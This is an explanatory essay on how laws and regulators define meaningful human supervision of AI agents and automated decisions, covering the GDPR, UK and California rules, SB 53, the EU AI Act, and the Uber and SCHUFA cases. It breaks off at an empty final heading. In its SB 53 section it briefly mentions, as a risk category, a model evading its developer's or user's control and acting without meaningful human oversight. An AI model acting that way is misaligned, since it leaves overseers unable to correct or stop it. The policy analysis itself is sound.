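# What counts as human supervision when defining autonomous AI operation

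## Why does the law need to say when an AI system is supervised?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as sending messages, running commands or making payments. Some agents stop and ask a person before they act. Others run for hours while someone glances at a log, or with nobody watching. Many laws and proposals set lighter rules for systems under human supervision and heavier rules, or a ban, for systems that operate autonomously. Which rules apply therefore depends on what counts as supervision, but few of these laws and proposals define it precisely. A person who checks every proposed payment against the contract surely supervises the agent, but it is much less clear whether a person who clicks "yes" two hundred times in a morning does.

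### How an agent asks for permission

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as a model working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan, and repeats until the task is done or it needs human input. Suppose an employee asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. The expense system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't have the cap amount, so it pauses and requests permission to open the expense policy on the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, Claude reads the policy and continues.

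That pause is a permission prompt, an agent's request for approval of one action. Approval means a human's consent to an action before it takes effect. Whether a prompt appears depends on the model, the user's settings and the surrounding software, which may include an instruction such as never to submit expenses without confirmation. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so someone can let Claude read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Changing one setting can therefore turn a closely supervised agent into an unsupervised one.

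A checkpoint is a point where an agent must stop until a human approves. One approval can cover a single action or a whole batch. In one mode of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, the user reviews and edits a complete plan, approves it once, and lets the agent execute it. The user can still intervene while the plan runs, meaning they can stop, change or reverse what the agent is doing.

People usually classify these arrangements by the human's role. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system takes it, while a human on the loop watches and can intervene. If the human does nothing, the system waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

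Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as "in" the loop, including people who have no real effect and many whom others would place "on" it. They chose this broad definition because existing law often puts people into automated processes without ensuring that they can do the job.

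Whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If an elevator's task is moving the car between floors, no human has been in the loop since elevator operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, a human is in charge of every trip. An AI agent always has a human in the loop in this second sense, because someone gave it the goal and other people designed the system and chose its training data. A law that accepted any human involvement would therefore count every AI system as supervised. It is more useful to ask whether a particular action is supervised, meaning that a human is involved in it enough that the rule in question does not count it as autonomous.

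### Exemption or obligation

Human involvement does two quite different jobs in law, and a definition that is tolerable for one can be terrible for the other.

First, the law may require human supervision of a system it already covers. The operator must then provide that oversight in addition to meeting the law's other requirements. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point to the European Union's AI Act, which makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Such duties are common. Ben Green, whose work Crootof and colleagues cite, compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions.

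Human involvement can also decide whether a law applies at all. The EU's data protection law places extra obligations on significant decisions that are "solely automated", and scholars disagree about how little human involvement takes a decision out of that class. When a developer keeps a human in the process because that costs less than following the rules for systems without one, Crootof and colleagues call it regulatory arbitrage. Their medical example is Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. American law exempts some software from the approval process for medical devices if it supports a health professional who can review its recommendations, and the Duke team worked closely with regulatory officials to make sure that their system qualified. There was nothing improper about using an exemption that Congress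 had created, but the exemption protects patients only if the professional actually reviews the software's recommendations.

A badly drafted definition of supervision, such as one that counts a click from someone who has read nothing, does more harm in a threshold test than in an oversight duty. Under an oversight duty, the public loses one safeguard, but the operator must still test the system, keep records, report accidents and meet the statute's other requirements, and the regulator can still object that the oversight is poor. Under a threshold test, the same click exempts the operator from all of these obligations. The operator may then have nothing to file, so the regulator may never learn that the system exists. A threshold test also gives firms a stronger incentive to use a token reviewer, because doing so saves them the cost of complying with the rest of the statute as well as some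 of their reviewers' time.

Weak oversight duties can still do harm. Sometimes a legislature tolerates a risky system mainly because a human oversees it, and then a duty that requires no real oversight can do nearly as much damage as an exemption that requires none. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers habitually add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without asking whether a person in that position can. Liability rules can make matters worse. If the law blames whoever made the final decision, a developer benefits from having someone there to take the blame, even someone with no effective way to change the outcome. Still, a bad threshold test also removes the other safeguards, which is a good reason to draft it more strictly than an oversight duty.

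### What hangs on it in proposals to restrict autonomous AI

The definition of supervision matters most in proposals to encourage AI tools and restrict autonomous systems, because these proposals depend on a threshold between the two. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a detailed proposal of this kind. Aguirre, a physicist, thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to steer developers towards "Tool AI" that stays under human control.

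Under his scheme, anyone who builds or operates a system with all three properties faces strict liability, so they answer for the harm it does even if they were not at fault. Executives are personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Several safe harbours let a developer return to ordinary fault-based liability. One covers "passive" AI, which has very little ability to act or to carry out complex multistep tasks "without direct human involvement and control". Licensing also depends on the three properties. A system strong in two of them needs registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before deployment. A system strong in all three needs a government's approval before training, and eventually a kill switch that nobody can remove. So for a model that is already general and expert, whether it counts as autonomous determines which of two very different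 regimes applies.

Aguirre counts a system's autonomy as strong if it can do complex, many-step work "without significant human oversight or intervention", or if someone could easily make it do so. The classification depends on what the system can do, however its owner uses it. If a user can turn off an agent's approval prompts by choosing "always allow", the agent does not count as passive, even if the developer ships it with every prompt switched on.

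That closes an obvious gap, but it doesn't define "significant" oversight or "direct" control, so nobody can say whether a system is able to operate without them. If a click is enough, a developer could build in a required click before every step and call the system passive. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre describes something much more demanding, in which humans are "deeply and centrally involved" and make the key decisions themselves, but the safe harbour for passive systems doesn't repeat that language. He leaves the definitions to company consortia working with nonprofits and government agencies, so the companies would help write the test that decides their own liability.

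Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) and oppose building the most autonomous class of agents. They argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and they sort systems into five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the model determines | What humans still control |
| --- | --- | --- |
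| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

This table doesn't account for human approval, so a multi-step agent that waits for a human before every payment sits on the same row as one that never waits. The problem is most serious at the highest level. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the capacity to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", and they contrast it with semi-autonomous systems, which "retain some level of human control". A coding agent that writes a program but needs a person's approval to run it looks fully autonomous by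 the table, since it creates and executes new code. It also looks semi-autonomous, and therefore acceptable, because a person can veto the code. Which reading is right depends on how effective that veto is, and a regulator can't judge whether it is effective enough from the phrase "some level" of control.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that users who answer prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve.

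### The cost of a strict definition

If a legislature responded by counting an action as supervised only when a competent person had examined and approved it, the rule would defeat the purpose of agents, which people deploy to avoid examining every action. Baum and colleagues imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts her mail, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to review each one properly, she would be back to doing her own correspondence. Anthropic likewise warns that an agent which stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this because it sells agents, but the point still holds.

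People also delegate to each other without approving every decision. A manager who hires a buyer does not countersign every order for printer paper. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu observes that organisations delegate because nobody can attend to everything, and that delegation is often necessary when work is complex or large in scale. Mateescu would set limits on it, such as spending caps and situations where the agent must seek fresh authorization.

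The worry that a strict definition of supervision would hinder useful delegation to AI agents is more serious if the law bans unsupervised agents than if it only imposes extra requirements on them. Extra requirements would make delegation that fails the definition more expensive, and perhaps it should be, but a ban would prohibit it.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a company has an AI agent that places orders, pays invoices and updates suppliers' details. It takes 200 consequential actions a day, and 2 of them are seriously wrong. One might send a payment to a fraudster's account, and the other might order ten times the quantity needed. One clerk reviews the agent's work. Agents of this kind are fairly new. In early 2025 Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases autonomously, but Mateescu now cites Microsoft's Copilot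 Actions, which can buy tickets and organise travel for users while they do something else.

Suppose the clerk must approve all 200 actions. Fifteen seconds is enough time to see a supplier's name and an amount, and at that rate the approvals take 50 minutes. Three minutes might allow a look at the contract and the bank details, but the approvals would then take 10 hours. An eight-hour day with no breaks or other duties leaves only 2 minutes and 24 seconds per action.

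Both versions of the job can leave the same record of 200 actions and 200 approvals. If the law only counts approvals, the company can comply with 50 minutes of review a day, and it saves more than nine hours of work by not requiring careful review. The clerk will also seem good at the job, because someone who approves everything unread is right 198 times out of 200. If the law requires three minutes of careful review for every action, the company needs more than one full-time reviewer to look for two errors a day. That expense is justified if an error can empty a bank account, but not if the worst outcome is having to return a box of toner.

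A rule for deciding whether the purchasing agent is supervised must therefore specify how often the agent has to ask for approval, whether for all 200 actions, for twenty of them, or once each morning for the day's plan. It must also specify when the agent has to ask, since a prompt before a toner order doesn't prevent an improper change to a supplier's bank details. The rule must state what power the clerk needs to intervene, and whether being able to halt or reverse a payment can substitute for having approved it. Finally, it must state how carefully the clerk has to consider a request for a click to count as a review.

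## What tests of human involvement do existing laws use?

The most developed legal tests of human involvement come from data protection law. European legislators wrote them for decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan, and not for software that does tasks such as ordering office supplies. Later laws use the same terms for quite different purposes, usually without the detail that regulators have added to them.

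### Decisions taken "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If "solely" is read literally, a company needs almost no human involvement to avoid this rule, because an employee who glances at the screen before the refusal goes out has taken part in the decision.

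The EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating" human involvement. An employee who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

"Actual influence" is hard to apply as a test. Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and agrees with the software each time because it is right. Her reviews have changed nothing, though she would have stopped a bad decision. A colleague who approves every file unread has the same record. The authorities surely meant to count the careful officer's reviews as human involvement and not her colleague's, but they gave no method for telling the two apart.

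A decision that fails the test is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a statute authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when an exception applies, the company must protect the person's interests, for instance by letting them obtain human intervention and contest the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 with a fine of €825 million against Uber.

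Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has now rewritten this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording, in the new Article 22A, puts the regulators' interpretation into law, so a token review clearly isn't enough. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful". Companies must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement do or don't count. Parliament must approve them, but a future government could use that power to accept quite superficial review.

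The Act also changed what happens when a decision counts as automated. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. A British company may now usually automate a significant decision if it informs the person, hears their objections, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data. The looser rules make a strict definition of human involvement less burdensome, because a company that can't afford a proper reviewer can admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. In the EU, it would need an exception from the ban.

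The same Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would seem to fall outside that definition even if the officer who could have objected never looked at it. If an opportunity to object were already "meaningful human involvement" under Article 22A, Parliament would have had no need for this separate wording. The Act also lets police and other law enforcement bodies skip the usual safeguards in some cases, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement.

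### What makes involvement meaningful

Two regulators have tried to specify what a reviewer must do. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on Article 22A in March 2026, and California's privacy agency has put its test into binding regulations.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) has five criteria for the human reviewer, who should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
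- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests

California's regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. As the National Law Review explains, substantial replacement means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

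Both regulators expect a competent reviewer who looks at the case and can overrule the system. California expects a little less training, since interpreting a score is easier than understanding how the system produced it and where it tends to go wrong. Neither sets a minimum time per decision.

Critics challenged the Californian agency over that omission, warning that companies would choose the minimum involvement and that people rely too heavily on automated advice even when they can reject it. One proposal would have required reviewers to have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the agency's replies to public comments, responds that the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. On that view, a reviewer who gets fifteen seconds for a three-minute job hasn't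 analysed the output, and the company is using automated decision technology even if its procedures manual describes the arrangement differently. The agency also said that a business cannot "self-certify" its way out of the rules.

That is a sensible reading, but the agency could easily have put it in the regulation. A company's lawyer will point out that the text mentions analysis but not time. The agency also told worried businesses that a reviewer need not examine "all" information, so a dispute over whether a hurried review was adequate can turn into one over which information was relevant.

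The ICO says the reviewer should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and that ad hoc spot-checks aren't enough. It objects that a decision nobody checks has no human involved in it, which is hard to dispute, even though there is a serious case for sampling in some kinds of work. Businesses asked California's agency to consider whether a reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate" instead of requiring a review of each result, but the agency refused to change the rule.

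The ICO also requires human involvement to come before the company applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Designing or building the system doesn't count, because that happens long before any particular case arises. Typing in the data doesn't count either. In one example, a bank's software sets customers' credit limits, and a human looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO treats those decisions as solely automated. A right to human review afterwards is a safeguard for people subject to automated decisions, so it doesn't prove that the original decisions weren't automated.

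Under the ICO's draft, a system can fall outside the rules if it only applies instructions that people wrote in advance. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO says the human made the decision and the software only applied it. Advance instructions no longer keep a system outside the rules once it evaluates personal information and reaches its own judgement, as when a lettings platform uses someone's rental history and behaviour to decide whether they may rent a property.

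Only part of the test in the ICO's draft is a legal requirement. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, a convention that Rijo (2026) mentions in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft uses "must" for the rule that involvement comes before the decision takes effect, and "should" for the five criteria and for keeping a record of what the human did. The examples also give little detail. In the one that passes the test, a manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness, but the ICO doesn't say how long she spent on it or whether she considered that the clock might be wrong.

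The guidance is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it until 29 May 2026 and scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The regulator will not withdraw the previous version until it finishes the new one, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and it plans to use the new guidance in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The code may deal with agents more directly, since the regulator spent October and November collecting evidence about them for it.

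### The same vocabulary in a law on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. All of these developers must report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by engaging in certain conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That conduct is either a cyberattack or an act that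 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The committee's list of definitions covers "deploy" and "foundation model", but not this phrase. Regulators have detailed what "meaningful" means in data protection law, but the word has no such detail here. The three nouns add to the uncertainty because, on an ordinary reading, any one of them takes the conduct outside the definition. Suppose an employee watches an agent's log while the agent drains thousands of bank accounts, and does nothing. The employee didn't intervene, but may well have exercised oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shortens the phrase to "without meaningful human intervention", and under that version the employee's watching wouldn't take the conduct outside the definition.

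The phrase also does not specify whose supervision counts. A criminal who directs an agent through a cyberattack and approves each step is supervising it, probably more closely than most office workers supervise their agents. Perhaps the legislature wanted to leave such attacks to ordinary criminal law and cover only models that act by themselves here. If so, whether an attack counts as a catastrophic risk under this heading depends on how closely the attacker supervised the agent, and it is odd to expect the model's developer to determine that.

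SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and this includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If an agent stole a billion dollars while someone clicked "approve", the developer would have to decide whether that person's role was meaningful to know whether this part of the law required a report, though a prudent developer would report anyway. Because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million, the vagueness of "meaningful" does less harm than it would in a scheme like Aguirre's, where the classification decides who faces strict liability.

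### Oversight as a duty

The tests described so far use human involvement to help decide which rules apply. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems the Act has already classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

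Unusually for a statute, the EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. But it requires only that the system's design enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. A provider could put a warning on the screen and a paragraph in the manual, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias could still approve every output.

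Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other systems, the appropriate oversight depends on the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. That flexibility is less of a problem in a duty to oversee systems than it would be in a test that decides whether a rule applies.

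The Article 14 duty doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment this summer postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the AI uses listed in the Act's Annex III. High-risk systems covered by existing EU product legislation have until 2 August 2028. Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 must comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell a hiring system to private employers in November 2027 that never has to meet Article 14, as long as the system isn't substantially modified later.

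### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In American contract law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual".

The definition of an electronic agent sets the weakest test of human involvement in any of these laws. It doesn't require the involvement to be meaningful, so a single click by someone who has read nothing is surely an "action by an individual". The definition has caused little trouble because no penalty depends on whether a system meets it. Its drafters wanted to make sure that automated contracts were valid. Electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. If a person does review the order, the company is bound in the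 ordinary way, so it has no reason to pretend that someone reviewed an order.

The table compares the tests. Its last column gives the result when nobody does what the test requires.

| Test | What the human must do | When | How often | If nobody does it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | Consider the relevant data, with authority and competence to change the decision | Before the final decision | Every significant decision about a person | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
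| UK Article 22A | Have "meaningful" involvement, which the Act doesn't define | In the taking of the decision | Every significant decision about a person | The company must provide safeguards; some uses of sensitive data are unlawful |
| ICO draft on Article 22A | Meet five criteria on review, influence, authority, training and data | Before the decision takes effect | Every such decision; spot-checks don't suffice | As for Article 22A |
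| UK intelligence services | Have an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | During the decision process | Every such decision | Restrictions on entirely automated decisions apply |
| California's privacy regulations | Understand the output, analyse it, and have authority to change the decision | Before the decision, by implication | Every significant decision about a consumer | The business owes a risk assessment, notice, access and a right to opt out |
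| SB 53 | Provide "oversight, intervention, or supervision", undefined | Not stated | Not stated | The conduct can count as a catastrophic risk, with planning and reporting duties |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | Be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | While the system is in use | No general frequency | The provider or user may be in breach of the Act |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Any "review or action" | Not stated | Each transaction | The contract is still valid |

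### The purchasing agent under each test

The data protection tests concern significant decisions about people, so they don't apply to most of the purchasing agent's 200 daily actions, which are orders and payments between companies. If the agent sends a large payment to a fraudster posing as a corporate supplier, the company may lose the money without having made an automated decision about a person under Article 22.

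A few of its actions might be different. Suppose five of the 200 on a typical day concern individuals, and one of these is a decision to stop paying a freelance photographer because her invoices look suspicious. The ICO gives a person's financial circumstances as one sign of a significant effect, and uses a bank account frozen over suspected fraud as an example. Withholding the photographer's income is fairly similar.

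For those five decisions, the clerk's fifteen-second approvals would probably fail under the EU guidelines, the ICO's draft and California's regulations. Approving a general plan each morning wouldn't work either, because the clerk wouldn't yet have seen the evidence against the photographer. Checking one decision in ten would leave most of them with no human involvement. But if the clerk spends three minutes on each of the five, the review takes fifteen minutes. The ICO's demand for review of every decision would be very time-consuming if it applied to all 200 actions, but it covers only these five.

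The company could also write a rule requiring the agent to reject any invoice without an order number. If the agent only applied that rule, the ICO would probably treat the rejection as the company's own decision. That reasoning would no longer apply if the agent assessed whether the photographer was honest.

California's regulations could also apply to the photographer if she lives there and the company is large enough to fall under the state's privacy law, because they cover independent contractors' work and pay. When a commenter complained that the regulations might cover AI agents that automate routine business functions, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that they apply to the extent that a business uses such tools to make significant decisions about consumers. Calling the software a purchasing agent therefore wouldn't exempt the decision about the photographer, but the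 regulations wouldn't extend to every toner order because of that decision.

SB 53 places no duties on the company because it buys its model rather than training one, and two bad actions a day fall far short of a billion-dollar incident. The Act doesn't class ordinary purchasing as high-risk, so Article 14 won't apply to it either. If the company used the same agent to screen job applicants, that use could come under Article 14 once the duty takes effect.

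The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies to the agent's ordinary American orders. If the agent orders ten times too much toner, the company can't get out of the contract merely by showing that no human looked at the order. The Act gives some protection to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but a company whose own agent makes a mistake generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The clerk's approval therefore barely changes the company's position under the Act, and the main legal reason to review the order carefully is that the company will have to pay for it.

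## When have courts and regulators refused to count a human reviewer?

### Hiring managers who read only the promising applications

Between March 2025 and January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, talked to more than 30 employers about automated hiring. Many used software that scores applicants for "fit" from their written answers and skills tests. The employers generally told managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who advanced, so most thought the software only supported their decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions.

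The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, includes a case study of a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one.

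So the same manager supervised the decisions about some candidates and not others. It makes little sense to ask whether the hiring process as a whole had human involvement, and the ICO says that the involvement must extend to every candidate. The manager's attention also went to the people who needed it least, because a green candidate who gets an interview has nothing to complain about, while a red one has lost the chance of a job. Employers have a commercial reason to review this way, since they waste an hour when they interview a weak candidate but never find out when they reject a strong one.

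The instruction to review everyone didn't help the employer in the case study, because the manager didn't follow it. Real employers similarly couldn't consistently show the ICO how they stopped managers from relying on the scores when applications piled up.

The ICO doesn't require an employer with thousands of applicants to have someone read every application, but an employer that leaves some unread must provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

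These findings came from voluntary conversations, not an audit or investigation, so they show how the regulator reads the law but are not a ruling against anyone. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations.

The purchasing agent could easily produce the same pattern. Suppose it marks 10 of its 200 daily proposals as doubtful and the rest as routine, and the clerk studies the 10 and approves the others without review. By the ICO's reasoning, the clerk has supervised 10 actions. This division of effort would be sensible if the agent's labels were reliable, but an agent that has mistaken a fraudulent invoice for a genuine one will probably mark it as routine.

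### Uber's risk team

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases brought by drivers who wanted to know how the algorithms of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola worked. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court read the GDPR's right to such information narrowly, applying it only to decisions that were solely automated. A driver could therefore get an explanation only if no human had really taken part in the decision.

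The case about dismissed drivers depended on that point. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. Its software scanned for signs of fraud, and staff on a risk team then decided whether to close an account. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, two employees had to agree. The lower court accepted this as human involvement.

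The appeal court did not accept Uber's human review as sufficient. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber described manual investigations by its team in Krakow but didn't show that these were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

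Uber lost the appeal because it had to prove that its Krakow staff had investigated each case carefully, and a description of its procedure wasn't proof. The staff may have done so, and the court did not find that they had approved the software's suspicions blindly. The reviewers had to be unanimous, but a second reviewer adds very little if both look at the same alert from the same software and neither gathers other information.

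Three of the four drivers won, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court ordered Uber to give them information about the decisions and rejected its argument that trade secrets justified withholding all of it. When Uber failed to comply, a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. Uber still said that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

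The Ola case concerned a fraud probability score, a profile of each driver's earnings and the allocation of journeys. Metikoš says the court largely granted the requests across all three cases, but he criticises the narrow reading of the right to an explanation. Under this reading, the person affected gets no explanation when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it, as often happens.

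In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million in a case where it found no human reviewer at all, whereas the Amsterdam judges had to decide whether a reviewer's work was good enough. The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

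Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. This only partly answers the regulator, which counts even a temporary suspension as a significant decision. A suspended driver stops earning immediately. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* quotes the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have looked at these decisions first. If the purchasing agent froze the freelance photographer's payments and queued her case for the clerk, the freeze might already be an automated decision, even if the clerk reviewed it carefully on Thursday.

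### When the score is the decision

In the Uber and Ola cases, the software and any reviewers belonged to the same company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, but lenders use those scores to decide whether to grant loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

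The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court read the word "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On whether the score significantly affected borrowers, the German court had found that a bank "draws strongly" on the score and that a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

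Under this reasoning, the bank employee's role is irrelevant because the court located the decision at an earlier stage, where no human was involved. The court therefore did not need to ask how long anyone at the bank spent on OQ's application. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment the same way, saying that even if people at the banks took part, they followed the scores almost every time.

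The CJEU ruled this way because it saw a risk of circumventing Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

The "almost all cases" test is a flawed measure of whether a reviewer is doing a proper job, though, because a diligent loan officer may also agree with good software nearly every time. The EU guidelines' test of actual influence has the same flaw. The court was deciding who owes a borrower an explanation, and for that purpose the score's influence matters more than the diligence of the bank's staff. A legislature that used the court's test to define supervision would penalise careful reviewers of accurate systems.

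The judgment is more useful as a guide to how a company presents information to its reviewer. Suppose the purchasing agent gives each of the photographer's invoices a fraud score, and the clerk stops payment whenever the score exceeds 80. The score alone then determines whether payment is stopped. If the clerk sees the score alongside the invoices and the photographer's emails, and sometimes pays her despite a score of 85, it is much harder to argue that the score was the decision.

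Several later decisions have applied the SCHUFA judgment or similar reasoning. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose score had led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority treated calculating and transmitting the score as a prohibited automated decision. But the authority accepted that the supplier's automated refusal could be justified as necessary for entering into a contract, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. PPC Land also reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

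Germany's Federal Court of Justice may limit how much the SCHUFA judgment helps people. At a hearing in June 2026, its judges expressed the preliminary view that a comprehensive right to information from SCHUFA exists only where automated decision-making takes place, according to Ad Hoc News. If the court adopts this view, borrowers may have to establish that a lender relied heavily on their score before they can learn how SCHUFA calculated it, and the lender has most of the evidence of that reliance. The SCHUFA judgment left a similar problem because, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

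### Officials who sign what their staff prepared

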